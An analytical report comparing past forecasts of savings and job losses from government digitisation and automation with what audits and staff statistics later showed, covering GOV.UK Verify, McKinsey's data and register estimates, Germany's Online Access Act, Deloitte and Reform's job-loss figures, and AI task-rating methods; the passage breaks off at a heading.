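For 2013–14, GDS claimed savings of £119 million from its website and service work. The National Audit Office's *The 2013-14 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2014) found the claim well documented, but the auditors had examined the method, not the accuracy of the figures. Much of the work was closing old websites, and the 2012 forecast had not included savings from that. The auditors also found mistakes in the savings GDS claimed from spending controls, which GDS corrected before publication.

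In 2015 the National Audit Office reported "little evidence that departments are making the expected savings" from digital services, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Digital services not saving government departments money, says NAO*. The civil service had shrunk from 492,000 people in March 2010 to 405,000 in December 2014, more than twice the cut of 40,000 posts in the forecast. According to the National Audit Office, departments made the cut mainly by hiring fewer people. They were under heavy pressure to reduce spending and would have cut posts with or without new websites, so the whole fall can't be credited to digital services.

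GDS had also chosen 25 large services to redesign as examples for the rest of government. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) reported that GDS compared ten years of expected benefits with development costs for the 22 services that had data. The benefits exceeded the costs in 12 and fell short in 10. In nearly two-thirds of the examples, the department improved the website but did not reconfigure the older systems behind it or make them more efficient. An online form can save citizens postage without reducing the department's staff costs if a clerk still has to copy the answers into an old database.

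The best evidence for the forecast comes from the Government Digital Service's own measurements. In *Digital marches on* (2014), it reported that the cost per transaction had fallen by 7% in cash terms, and 10% after inflation, over a year and a half. This was the right thing to measure, but an average cost also falls when more people use a service on the same budget, so the figures do not prove that spending fell.

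Good cost figures remained hard to find. In *Digital transformation in government* (2023), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 11 government digital strategies in about 25 years and found that services often lacked timely figures on their costs. In 2025 auditors still warned that departments often did not know what drove the cost of individual activities (PublicTechnology, *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds*, 2025). Without those figures, no one can test forecasts of savings from moving users to cheaper channels, including the £4 billion in the British government's 2025 estimate.

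### GOV.UK Verify

An online service has to confirm a person's identity before it can pay them a benefit or show them their tax record. GDS built GOV.UK Verify so that people could prove their identity once and then use the same log-in across government. Users chose a company such as the Post Office, Barclays or Experian, which checked their passport or driving licence and other records, including credit history. GDS paid the company for each successful sign-up.

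GDS forecast the benefits itself, in a series of business cases that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office approved. In October 2016 it expected Verify to produce £2.5 billion of benefits over ten years, £873 million of it in the first four. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) set these forecasts beside the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result | Result as share of forecast |
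|---|---|---|---|
| People signed up by April 2020 | 25 million | 5.4 million, on the 2018 trend | 22% |
| Government services connected by March 2018 | 46 | 17 | 37% |
| Sign-up attempts that succeed | 90% | 48% in February 2019 | 53% |
| Income from departments in 2017–18 | £19 million | £1.3 million billed | 7% |
| Benefits from 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million, GDS's revised estimate | 25% |

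Verify's failure had more to do with low take-up than with technology. Government project reviewers called the platform an "innovative technical success" in 2017 but noted that it needed far more users to pay off. It lacked them partly because GDS had not required departments early on to use it. HMRC kept its own log-in system, partly because Verify could not handle businesses or accountants acting for their clients. Of the 19 services that used Verify in February 2019, 11 also offered another way to log in.

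Other users struggled to use Verify, which added work for two public bodies instead of saving them money. The Department for Work and Pensions had planned to use it for 90% of people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but only 38% of claimants who tried could prove their identity online. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years on checking the others by hand. Farmers who needed Verify for subsidy claims also struggled, and the agency that paid them went back to its earlier registration process.

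Low take-up undermined several parts of the forecast. GDS had expected the average price of each sign-up to fall as numbers grew, but it stayed above £20. GDS had also planned to recover its costs by charging departments £1.20 a year per user, but there were few users to charge for, and by 2019 only HMRC had paid its invoices. These assumptions seemed reasonable given 25 million users, but none had been tested separately from that number.

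GDS had early warning that its forecasts were too high. By April 2016 about 660,000 people had signed up, against a forecast of 1.4 million. The October 2016 business case cut the number expected by April 2017 from 4.4 million to 1.8 million, but kept the forecast of 25 million users by April 2020. Reaching that total would have required about 150,000 sign-ups a week for three years. In 2018 there were about 30,000 a week.

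Even the reduced benefits are doubtful. About £148 million of the remaining £217 million was money that government had supposedly avoided spending on another identity system, at £37 million a year. GDS had claimed the same annual amount since 2012–13 because the Department for Work and Pensions had not built its own system. Over eight years that is £296 million, almost twice the £154 million that GDS had spent on Verify and its predecessor by September 2018. A separate system would also have had running costs, but it is hard to see why one department's system should cost so much more than a service for the whole of government. The auditors could not reproduce or validate the estimate. GDS itself classed the benefits as non-cash-releasing, so they would not necessarily have reduced any budget.

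The 25% in the table compares a forecast with a later forecast by the same organisation, so it is not a realisation rate. Benefits of £217 million would barely have covered the £212 million that GDS had planned to spend over those four years. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Government flagship digital identification system failing its users*, GDS later put the benefits over Verify's whole life at £366 million, about 15% of the original £2.5 billion. In October 2018 the government announced that it would stop funding Verify in March 2020.

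No consultancy or technology supplier made these forecasts, so a wish to sell something cannot explain the error. The auditors blamed unclear objectives and optimism bias, the recorded tendency of planners to understate costs and overstate benefits. But GDS also needed approval and money to continue, and all five business cases for Verify and its predecessor concluded that the project was worth it. GDS's motive resembles a supplier's, and asking who paid for a forecast will not reveal it when the forecaster is also requesting the budget.

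### Productivity over decades

To measure whether a whole agency became more productive as it computerised, someone has to add up all its work and all its inputs over many years, which project figures don't do. Patrick Dunleavy and Leandro Carrera, who worked at the London School of Economics, did this for British government agencies in *Growing the Productivity of Government Services* (2013). Like the ONS, they weighted each activity by its unit cost, then divided the total by the agency's spending.

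Productivity rose gradually in customs, where traders and officials had moved to electronic declarations. It also rose in tax, after a slower start. In social security it barely grew, although the benefits agencies had spent heavily on computers too. Dunleavy and Carrera attribute the differences to management, organisational culture and frequent policy changes as well as technology.

The Cabinet Office's 2012 count of transactions fits this pattern. HMRC handled 547 million of its 640 million transactions digitally, including automated ones, while the Department for Work and Pensions handled 2 million of 55 million. The benefits system had bought computers, but its contact with claimants had not moved online. A forecaster who used customs or tax as the model for benefits offices would have expected gains that did not come.

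## McKinsey's estimates for European governments, 2011 and 2017

In 2011 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, published *Big data*. The report estimated that European governments could create about €250 billion of value a year, equal to roughly 0.5% annual productivity growth, by making better use of the records they held. This was a single figure for public administration across Europe, although customs, tax and benefits agencies had gained very different amounts from their computers even within one country.

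In 2016 McKinsey revisited this estimate and published its view of how much governments had achieved, which few forecasters do. In 2017 it made a second estimate, for Germany, where federal auditors have since examined the programme that should have delivered much of the gain.

### What the €250 billion contained

The estimate was top-down. McKinsey assumed that better use of data could cut the cost of administrative work by 15–20%, for example if agencies shared records and automated routine decisions. It then added money from reducing fraud and error in benefit payments and from collecting more of the tax owed. The total was €150 billion to €300 billion a year, with administrative savings as the largest part.

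Invented numbers can illustrate the second and third parts. If an agency pays out €10 billion in benefits and loses 2% of it to fraud and mistakes, matching claims against tax records might stop 30% of the losses and save €60 million. If a tax authority collects €92 billion of the €100 billion due, closing a tenth of the gap would bring in €800 million.

Recovered tax and avoided overpayments are cash, whereas savings on administration may only free staff time. But only the administrative savings are a productivity gain in the usual sense, since collecting unpaid tax moves money from taxpayers to the state without providing more service.

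In its 2011 report, McKinsey estimated potential gains over a decade. Government Technology, an American trade magazine, quotes the report's condition that the gains would come "as long as the right policies and enablers are in place".

### McKinsey's own review in 2016

In *The Age of Analytics*, McKinsey estimated how much of the 2011 potential organisations had captured in the five areas that the earlier report had covered:

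| Area | Share of potential captured by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Location-based services | 50–60% |
| US retail | 30–40% |
| Manufacturing | 20–30% |
| EU public sector | 10–20% |
| US health care | 10–20% |

For European governments, 10–20% of €250 billion is €25–50 billion a year. Applying the same percentages to McKinsey's full 2011 range gives €15–60 billion. For US health care, where RAND's forecast for electronic records had also fallen short, 10–20% of McKinsey's $300 billion estimate is $30–60 billion.

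McKinsey gave each area a range ten percentage points wide and called the numbers directional, meaning that they show roughly how far an area has come. Governments do not keep accounts of what they save through data analytics, so McKinsey had no recorded savings to compare with its estimate. The 10–20% is therefore one estimate divided by another, which makes it a weaker realisation rate than an auditor could calculate from a ministry's spending.

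The ranking of the areas is more believable than the percentages. A location service gains a user whenever somebody buys a smartphone, but a ministry that wants to check benefit claims against tax records may need a new law and another ministry's agreement.

National statistics could not have settled the matter either. Productivity growth of 0.5% a year adds up to about 5% over ten years. If governments had captured 10–20% of that by 2016, their productivity would have been 0.5–1% higher than otherwise, or about 0.1–0.2% for each year since 2011. A gain that small would be impossible to distinguish from the other influences on public spending.

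The review came halfway through the decade McKinsey's estimate covered, and new technology often spreads slowly at first. Still, to reach the full potential by 2021, governments would have had to achieve between four and nine times as much of it in the second half of the decade as in the first.

### Was the potential overhyped?

McKinsey concluded in 2016 that it had not overhyped the potential of data, and that the range of uses for it had grown since 2011. The low figure for governments neither contradicts nor supports these conclusions.

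A capture rate for the whole public sector combines how many agencies use a technology with how much each of them gains, so it can't show by itself whether McKinsey's estimate was sound. A 15% capture rate could mean that 15% of agencies have adopted data analytics and each has gained everything McKinsey expected. The estimate would then be sound, and the other agencies would only need to adopt the technology too. The same rate could also mean that 60% of agencies have adopted it and each has gained a quarter of what McKinsey expected. Governments could then never capture more than 25% of the potential, and the 2011 figure would be four times too high.

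Evidence from the agencies that had adopted the technology most fully could have shown whether McKinsey's estimate was too high or adoption was slow. If those agencies had cut administrative costs by, say, 4% when McKinsey had assumed 15–20%, the estimate was too high, even if other agencies were also slow to adopt the technology. The test would also have needed similar agencies without the technology for comparison. Tax would have been a good place to start, since some tax authorities, including HMRC in Britain, publish regular estimates of the tax they fail to collect. If that gap had stayed the same after years of data matching, it would have counted against the estimate.

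McKinsey sells advice on data analytics, so it had a commercial reason to say that large gains were still available. It still deserves credit for publishing a result as low as 10–20%. Nobody appears to have tested the €250 billion estimate again since then, although the decade ended in 2021.

### The 2017 study of German registers

A register is an official collection of data that authorities need to provide a service, such as records of residents, vehicles or companies. Germany had more than 200 registers in 2017, many of them split into local versions with different designs. The registers did not exchange data, so a parent applying for parental allowance had to submit paper proof of facts that another office already held.

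The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat, an independent council that checks the cost of new laws and is attached to the German chancellery, commissioned a study of how to fix this. McKinsey produced it with the Federal Statistical Office and a law professor, Mario Martini (Nationaler Normenkontrollrat, 2017). In *Mehr Leistung für Bürger und Unternehmen* (2017), McKinsey estimated that digitising the 35 most important services for citizens and the 30 most important for companies, using linked registers, could save about €6 billion a year.

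| Who would gain | Effort at the time | Effort afterwards | Value of the saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 178 million hours | 94 million hours | €1.4 billion |
| Companies | €1.9 billion | €0.9 billion | €1.0 billion |
| Authorities | 109 million hours | 45 million hours | €3.9 billion |

McKinsey built this estimate from the bottom up, in more detail than the figure for Europe. It divided each application into five steps and used the Federal Statistical Office's data on how long each step took. It counted no saving for finding out what to apply for, because linked registers would not help with that. It estimated that pre-filled forms would save citizens 24 million hours. The largest saving, about another 41 million hours, would come from not having to obtain certificates, and most of the rest would come from shorter waits and fewer journeys.

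McKinsey's weakest assumption for citizens was the share who would use the online services. It assumed 80%, because about 80% of the 956 people it had surveyed in six large cities said they would prefer to deal with authorities online. For companies it assumed 100%. Neither the 80% nor the Cabinet Office's 82%, which was based on what people were able to do, shows how many people complete a real application.

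The authorities' €3.9 billion saving values 64 million hours of staff time at about €61 each. At 1,600 working hours a year, those hours equal some 40,000 full-time posts, as many as the British government said it would have to cut to realise its own 2012 forecast. McKinsey did not propose cutting these posts. It suggested that staff could spend the time advising the public, which would make the saving non-cash-releasing. Yet in the foreword, the council's chairman, Johannes Ludewig, wrote of a savings potential of more than €6 billion a year and of "significantly lower costs than today".

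McKinsey based its estimate of staff time on data from the Federal Statistical Office and an association of municipal IT providers, supplemented by the British labour ministry's experience of modernising its administration. The ministry was a questionable model, because productivity in British social security had grown little.

The study compared the savings with a one-off investment of about €2.5 billion. Of this, €0.6–0.8 billion was for the registers and their pilot project. The other €1.7 billion was the cost of digitising 60 services, as calculated in an earlier study for the council. That figure included five years of running costs, so it was not purely an investment. The linked registers would also cost €160–200 million a year to run. These costs would be small compared with the €6 billion in savings, if the savings materialised.

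McKinsey also warned, without giving a figure, that a new law on online services could not succeed unless Germany modernised its registers first.

### The Online Access Act and the missed deadline

That law, the Onlinezugangsgesetz (Online Access Act) of August 2017, required the federal government, the states and the municipalities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. Their joint programme began in 2018, according to the closing report of the IT-Planungsrat (2025), the council in which the federal government and the states coordinate their IT.

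The federal government budgeted €3.5 billion for the act between 2018 and 2023, as Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, reported in *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2025). That is €1 billion more than McKinsey's total, although the act covered many more services than McKinsey had costed. A lack of federal money therefore probably doesn't explain what followed.

The programme relied on a principle called "one for all". One state would build an online service and run it centrally for the others, so that 16 states and 11,000 municipalities did not each pay for their own. A service that cost €1.6 million to build would cost each state €100,000 if all 16 used it, but there would be no saving if only the state that built it did.

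The federal government gave the states about €500 million for these shared services without first checking whether they made economic sense, according to the Bundesrechnungshof. Most of the services worked in only one state or municipality, or nobody used them. heise online's *Federal Audit Office*, citing an unpublished audit, reported that only 5% were in use as widely as planned in July 2024. A service officially counted as available throughout a state once it was online for only half of the state's authorities or half of its population, according to the IT-Planungsrat (2024).

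Official totals looked better. The same council's count of services rose from 45 at the end of 2021 to 108 at the deadline, but had reached only 139 in October 2024, 22 months later. Such a count also depends on what qualifies as a service, and *Behörden Digimeter 2026* (2026), a stocktake by the German economic research institute Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft, calls the earlier way of calculating progress "distorted".

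Central tools that authorities needed also came late:

- **User account:** The federal government decided at the start of 2017 to develop one account for citizens to identify themselves everywhere. A version that met the act's requirements went online only in summer 2021, and by then federal authorities, states and municipalities had built their own.
- **Chatbots:** The government decided on a shared platform in January 2018 and had a text-based version ready in January 2025.
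- **Federal portal:** Only 24 of 200 federal authorities had put access to their services on it.
- **Smartphone identity card:** The interior ministry judged in 2021 that the project would "most probably" fail. The government still made it a flagship, spent more than €90 million on it and then abandoned it.

Parliament amended the act in 2024. The committee examining the bill acknowledged in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2024) that digitisation and satisfaction had fallen short of what citizens and companies expected. Federal authorities now have until the end of 2029 to digitise their main services from the application to the decision.

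Modernising the registers took even longer. The IT-Planungsrat's *Sachstandsbericht Gesamtsteuerung Registermodernisierung* (2025), which covers February to May 2025, shows that work on the national system for exchanging register data had only begun. Other authorities had been able to use a reference environment for it since February. McKinsey's condition for success was therefore still unmet more than two years after the deadline, and its 2017 warning proved more accurate than its €6 billion estimate.

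No realisation rate is available for the €6 billion, because nobody has published figures for how many hours citizens and authorities saved. They probably saved some time, since an online form can save a journey even when the applicant still has to upload a birth certificate. But a finance minister who had counted on the authorities' €3.9 billion a year from 2023 would have expected €11.7 billion by the end of 2025, when the system meant to produce those savings did not yet exist.

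### The position in 2026

Baden-Württemberg's state audit office, the Rechnungshof, found in *Digitale Zugänge zur Verwaltung* (2026) that digitisation was still too slow but had made important progress in the previous two years, with register modernisation playing a central role. Results differ between states, and Saxony ranked second to last in December 2025, according to the Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Umsetzung des Onlinezugangsgesetzes* (2026).

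The federal government adopted a new modernisation agenda in October 2025. Parliament's budget committee asked the new digital ministry to manage it by targets and indicators, and asked the Bundesrechnungshof to check. In *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2026), the auditors judged the targets too vague. One is for authorities to be using AI applications to automate services within six months. It doesn't specify which services or how many, so one application in one office could meet it. Another is "clear added value" for citizens and companies, with no indicator to measure it.

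The ministry had promised a tool for tracking all the measures within four months. In July 2026 it expected the tool to be in regular use in the autumn at the earliest, a year after the government adopted the agenda. The measures had no start dates, so delays would go unnoticed. The Bundesrechnungshof also reported that important technical standards were still undecided for shared software components that the government wants to provide at the start of 2028. If this continues, a forecast of what AI will save the German administration will be as hard to check as the forecast for registers.

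### A firm's check and the auditors' check

McKinsey estimated what percentage of a potential gain had been achieved, while the Bundesrechnungshof examined whether the government had managed its programme properly and reported the money spent, tools delivered and services in use. The auditors did not test the €6 billion figure, and had no reason to, since no ministry had committed itself to it.

The auditors' findings are easier to trust because others could contest them. The auditors had access to government files and surveyed the federal government and the states, and their reports include the ministry's replies. For instance, the digital ministry insisted that the old targets for the Online Access Act had been clear enough. The auditors answered that the target of "continuous harmonisation" of online platforms would have been met even if fewer than 24 authorities had used the federal portal.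 Readers can judge for themselves who is right. In 2016, McKinsey set the benchmark, took the measurements and drew the conclusion itself, and nobody outside the firm had the information to dispute its band of 10–20%.

Auditors are also biased, because their job is to find waste. Projects that went wrong, such as the smartphone identity card, are more useful to them as examples than a form that works. The share of services in use is less affected by this bias than a list of failures, because it covers the whole programme.

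McKinsey built its German model on the Federal Statistical Office's data for each step of an application. The office could properly test the estimate, without relying on either party's judgement, by timing the same 65 services again and comparing the hours with those of 2017. Calculating a realisation rate from the difference would also require an estimate of how many of the services would have gone online anyway.

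## Forecasts that automation would replace government staff: Deloitte and Reform, 2016 and 2017

McKinsey suggested that German officials could use the hours they saved to advise the public, but other forecasters estimated how many government posts could disappear. In October 2016 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte forecast that Britain could lose up to 861,000 public sector posts by 2030, or 16% of the workforce. In *The State of the State 2016-17* (2016), a report produced with the think tank Reform, Deloitte said this would cut the wage bill by £17 billion a year. Four months later Reform published its own estimate that nearly 250,000 administrative posts could go.

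The second estimate does not corroborate the first, because both rely on the same study of which occupations computers could take over.

### How a rating of technology became a number of jobs

Two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, published that study, *The Future of Employment*, in 2013. They and a group of machine-learning specialists read official descriptions of 70 American occupations and labelled each as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to estimate the probability that each of about 700 occupations could be automated. Occupations scored low if they required persuading or caring for people, having original ideas, or handling objects in unpredictable surroundings.

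A score of 96% for clerks means that the model gave a 96% probability that clerical work belonged with the automatable occupations. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate, and they gave only a rough time frame of perhaps a decade or two.

Forecasters estimated job losses by multiplying each occupation's score by the number of people working in it. For example, a score of 96% for 1,000 clerks gave 960 lost posts. But the score is the probability that computers could do the work of the whole occupation, which means all 1,000 clerks or none. The 960 is an average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, not a prediction that 40 clerks would remain.

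### Deloitte's three groups

Deloitte's *Automation set to transform public services* (2016), the press release for the forecast, divided public sector jobs into three groups. Administrative and operative jobs, such as data entry and hospital portering, numbered 1.3 million and had a 77% chance of automation. Interactive jobs, such as teaching, social work and policing, numbered 2.6 million and had a 23% chance. Cognitive jobs, such as finance director and chief executive, numbered 1 million and had a 14% chance.

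Multiplying the size of each group by its probability gives about 1.7 million jobs, twice the headline figure. Deloitte's total is lower because it counted only occupations that it judged to exist solely in the public sector. This presumably excludes a council's accounts clerks, since private firms employ accounts clerks too. Deloitte did not list the occupations it included, so nobody else can reproduce its total.

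The steepest fall it described was among local government administrators, from 87,000 posts in 2015 to 4,000 in 2030. Public Finance's *Masses of public sector jobs ‘could be lost to automation’* (2016) left out the words "local government", which made it sound as if only 4,000 administrators would remain in the whole public sector. The number of local government administrators had already fallen by 12,000 between 2001 and 2015, but it would have to fall more than six times as fast to reach 4,000 by 2030.

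Some of the other projections are harder to believe. Deloitte projected that the number of care workers would fall to 151,000, although it had risen from 213,000 to 331,000 since 2001. An ageing population needs more care, and care work largely involves the kind of personal contact that Frey and Osborne considered hard to automate. Deloitte expected the number of nurses to fall by only 3%.

Deloitte acknowledged that automation would be gradual and that people might resist it, so its figure was an estimate of what automation could achieve by a given date. *The new machinery of government*, a Deloitte brochure promoting clerical automation to public bodies, omits these caveats. It gives 861,000 as the number of jobs "forecast to be displaced" by 2030, and the saving as £15 billion instead of £17 billion. Deloitte had a commercial interest in that forecast because it was selling the technology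 the forecast depended on.

### Reform's 248,860 posts

Reform, a charity, showed its working in more detail. Hitchcock, Laycock and Sundorph (2017), in *Work in progress*, added up four groups of staff:

| Staff | Posts at the time | Share that could go | Posts that could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government administrators | 137,460 | 96% | 131,962 |
| NHS administrators outside primary care | 112,726 | 81% | 91,308 |
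| GP receptionists | not stated | from one provider's staffing | 24,000 |
| Police administrators | 1,640 | 97% | 1,590 |
| Total | | | 248,860 |

The three percentages come from Frey and Osborne. Hitchcock and colleagues pointed out that a job can be partly automated and that it is better to look at the tasks within it, but they still applied the percentages to whole jobs.

The figure for receptionists is weak for a different reason, because it comes from one "pioneering" GP provider with up to five clinicians for every receptionist, when the national average was 1.4. PwC had similarly applied one Doncaster hospital's potential to the whole NHS in 2013.

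Reform's main evidence that such cuts were possible was HMRC, which had shrunk from 96,000 staff to 60,000 in a decade as it moved services online. The report's summary describes these as administrative staff, but the main text gives the same numbers for HMRC's whole workforce. HMRC has since grown to more than 70,000 staff, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers*. It added over 4,000 in the year to June 2026.

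### Hours freed in the US federal government

In *How much time and money can AI save government?* (2017), Deloitte's American researchers Viechnicki and Eggers argued that technology usually takes over particular tasks and leaves the rest of the job, so they forecast hours saved instead of posts lost. Later forecasters, including the Tony Blair Institute, also based their forecasts on tasks.

Viechnicki and Eggers used a US Department of Labor database of 19,125 tasks to estimate how federal civilian staff spent their 4.3 billion working hours a year. They then simulated how much less time each task might take. They assumed larger reductions for less important tasks, and on average no reduction for tasks in jobs that call for social skill, creativity or dexterity. Three levels of investment in AI gave three results, all for five to seven years ahead:

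| Investment | Starting assumption for the fall in task time | Hours freed per year | Share of all hours | Value in salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 96.7 million | 2.2% | $3.3 billion |
| Medium | 100% | 634 million | 14.6% | $21.6 billion |
| High | 200% | 1.2 billion | 27.9% | $41.1 billion |

A fall of 200% is possible because the two researchers measured each change against the average of the old and new values. On that scale, 200% means that a task takes no time, 100% means that it takes a third of the original time, and 20% means that it takes about 18% less time.

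The assumption behind the high case came from a single project, in which an Army laboratory automated the testing of circuits on silicon wafers and made it 60 times faster. There is no reason to expect the same from claims forms or personnel files. Viechnicki and Eggers presented the high case as a ceiling and considered the medium case realistic, but FedScoop's headline, *AI could save agencies $41B annually*, used the highest figure. Federal News Network's *How automation could free up millions of hours of federal employee time* reported a range from Eggers that started at 266 million hours, nearly three times the published low case.

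This forecast was for five to seven years after 2017, or 2022 to 2024, so its date has passed, unlike those of the British forecasts. The closest thing to a measured result is the number of hours that agencies reported saving with robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats routine clerical tasks such as copying data between systems. *Assessing the State of Federal Robotic Process Automation* (2022), a government summary of a survey of 49 agency programmes, reported almost 1,000 automations and almost 1.5 million hours freed.

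That is about 0.03% of the hours federal staff work, or roughly 720 full-time posts in a workforce of two million. It is 1.6% of Deloitte's low case and 0.2% of its medium case. These percentages don't measure exactly how much of the forecast came true, because RPA is only one form of automation, the survey missed programmes that did not reply, and agencies had up to three more years after 2021, until 2024, to reach the forecast. The comparison is still reasonable, because Deloitte based its medium case on the time that RPA projects saved in back offices.

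The most likely explanation is that the software worked but took over very few tasks. A thousand automations freed about 1,500 hours each, less than one person's working year.

The hours also did not represent a cut in staff. In the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *The State of Federal RPA* (2020), the officials who run these programmes said they aimed to move employees from low-value to high-value work. They also counted the hours themselves and had an interest in showing that their programmes succeeded.

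### British headcount since 2016

Deloitte put the public sector workforce at 5.3 million in 2016. By June 2026 it was 6.21 million, according to the ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026). The increase of about 900,000 is slightly larger than the number of jobs Deloitte thought could be lost. Some of it may reflect reclassification rather than hiring, because statisticians sometimes move large organisations from the private sector to the public. The ONS release does not count staff by occupation, so it cannot show what happened to the 87,000 local government administrators.

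The civil service, a much smaller group that excludes teachers, police and NHS staff, is a closer test of Reform's estimate. It grew by 36%, from the equivalent of 384,230 full-time staff in June 2016 to 523,185 in June 2026.

Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*, reported that the civil service's most junior grades, administrative assistants and administrative officers, fell from 37.9% of the workforce in 2016 to 24.5% in 2026, the first time their share had dropped below a quarter. The fall in share overstates the support for Reform's forecast, because total headcount rose from 416,000 to 557,000 over the same period. The shares imply that the number of junior staff fell from about 158,000 to about 136,000. Even if that number had not fallen, the share would have dropped to 28%, because the government hired so many people at higher grades.

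Most of the decline in junior staff also came before the forecasts. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) counted more than 224,000 full-time equivalents at these grades in 2010 and 119,000 in 2025. Reform's figure for 2016 was 137,460. If staff were counted the same way, over 80% of the fall happened in the first six years, when the government was cutting spending hard.

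Automation explains only part of the fall in clerical posts after 2016. The Institute for Government's *Civil service grades* finds clear evidence of automation in HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions, but gives "grade inflation" as the major cause. Managers who could not raise pay promoted people sooner or advertised the same work at a higher grade. When an administrative officer becomes an executive officer but keeps the same caseload, the statistics show one fewer clerical post, even though no work has been automated.

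### What headcount can and cannot show

Brexit and the pandemic affected civil service numbers far more than software did. The Independent's *How many people work in the UK Civil Service?* attributes 40,000 extra staff between 2016 and the pandemic to Brexit, and reports another 56,000 between March 2020 and March 2022. ICAEW's *Chart of the week* notes that the UK took back work on customs, farm subsidies and much regulation from the EU. Demand on frontline services also rose. Since 2016 the largest absolute increase, more than 63,000 people, has been in operational delivery, the profession that includes prison officers, asylum caseworkers and benefits staff.

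Automation could therefore have removed a lot of work without reducing total headcount. If it had saved the equivalent of 50,000 civil servants since 2016 while new duties required 190,000 more, headcount would have risen by 140,000, which is almost exactly what happened. Headcount would also have risen by 140,000 if automation had saved nothing and new duties had required 140,000 more staff, so the total doesn't show whether automation saved any work.

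Jobs can also change completely and survive. The US Geological Survey once employed skilled staff to draw contour lines by hand. Viechnicki and Eggers recount that after it switched to digital maps, it needed only a tenth as many cartographers as at its peak. Yet the number of cartographers and map-measurement specialists employed across all American governments rose from 2,140 in 1999 to 5,240 in 2015, as people found new uses for cheaper maps.

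However, headcount is a fair test of one part of Deloitte's forecast, the £17 billion saving. The firm described this as a saving on the public sector wage bill in 2030 compared with 2015, not compared with what the 2030 bill would otherwise have been. A public sector with 900,000 more people than in 2016 has not made that saving, regardless of what its software can do.

### What would have to happen by 2030

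On this reading, the forecast could still come true only if the public sector shrank from 6.21 million people to about 4.44 million in roughly four years, a loss of 1.8 million people, or more than a quarter of its staff. The alternative is to count any post that would have existed without automation. That makes the target easier to reach, but confirming that the government had reached it would require an estimate of how large the public sector would otherwise have been.

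Reform's 2017 forecast implied that the number of administrators in central government would fall from 137,460 to about 5,500 within 10 to 15 years, or by 2032 at the latest. In 2025 there were 118,625 staff in the junior grades, 4% fewer than a year earlier. If the number kept falling at that rate, about 97,000 would remain in 2030.

Frey and Osborne's high automation rating for clerical work still looks sound, because software can now read a form, draft a reply and update a record. Deloitte and Reform went wrong by treating that rating as a staffing forecast, without allowing for new work or for managers who move clerks to other duties.

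### Do the staff cuts of 2025 and 2026 rely on AI?

Successive British governments have promised a smaller civil service, but the cuts they have planned are much smaller than the forecasts. In 2025 Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, said she was confident of removing 10,000 posts, about a thirteenth of Reform's figure for central government. The Cabinet Office announced plans to cut 1,200 jobs and the Department for Business and Trade 1,500, while the Department for Transport opened a voluntary exit scheme for 300. The number of civil servants fell by 1,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

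The government has given mostly financial reasons for the cuts. *Whitehall Monitor 2026* connects them to targets for administrative budgets, and attributes the slower growth in staff numbers to recruitment falling by over 30% in a year. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD biannual civilian personnel report* (2026) attributes a fall of 451 civil servants to a focus on affordability. AI is mentioned more as a future possibility. In Civil Service World's *'Really crude headcount cuts won't work'*, one expert said it might save effort in benefit fraud work and some court processes.

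The cuts also fall on different jobs from the ones forecast to go. The Institute for Government expects the exit schemes to remove grade 6 and 7 posts in particular. Senior managers and specialists hold these posts, and Deloitte and Reform expected automation to support their work, not replace it.

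## Forecasts built from task ratings: the Tony Blair Institute, BCG and Public First

Since 2023, most forecasts of AI's effects have used ratings of individual tasks, as Deloitte's American researchers did in 2017, instead of ratings of whole occupations, as Frey and Osborne did. This method requires thousands of ratings, which forecasters often get from an AI model.

### From a list of tasks to a sum of money

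Suppose a benefits officer works 1,600 hours a year and spends 30% of them reading applications, 20% writing letters and 50% talking to claimants. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. The forecaster rates each task. AI could halve the reading time and cut the writing time by 40%, but it would not shorten the conversations.
2. The officer would save 240 hours of reading and 128 hours of writing. The total of 368 hours is 23% of the year.
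3. The department employs 10,000 such officers at £40,000 each, so the forecast saving is 23% of £400 million, or £92 million a year.

Half of the officer's time is exposed to AI in this example, but the saving also depends on how much faster AI makes the exposed tasks. If AI cut reading time by a quarter rather than half, the forecast would fall from £92 million to £62 million. To save the £92 million in cash, the department would have to cut 2,300 posts.

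### The Tony Blair Institute's ratings

In July 2024 the Tony Blair Institute applied this method to the British public sector, which employs nearly 6 million people. It took its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its researchers decided that asking human experts to rate 19,281 tasks would be impractical, so they used GPT-4, then the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024) printed extracts from the procedure, and the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024) gives more detail, because the institute later used the same method for private companies. The rating worked roughly as follows:

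1. GPT-4 sorted each task by features that affect whether AI can do it, such as ethical concerns or the place where the work happens.
2. The researchers used these answers to write a new prompt for each task, which included a first judgement of whether AI could probably do it.
3. GPT-4 chose the type of AI tool that would suit the task, estimated how much time it would save and judged whether it would be worth the cost.
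4. The researchers combined the results for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take more time, and matched the occupations to British workers in the Labour Force Survey.

The tools ranged from free chatbots and office software to cheap sensors and advanced robots, so the estimate covers far more than generative AI. For expensive equipment, the researchers ignored any saving of less than 10% of an occupation's time, because few employers would find equipment that saved so little worth buying.

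The Tony Blair Institute concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public sector tasks and save a fifth of all staff time. If those tasks take about as long as others, AI would have to roughly halve the time spent on them to save that much.

### The claimed return of £9 for each £1

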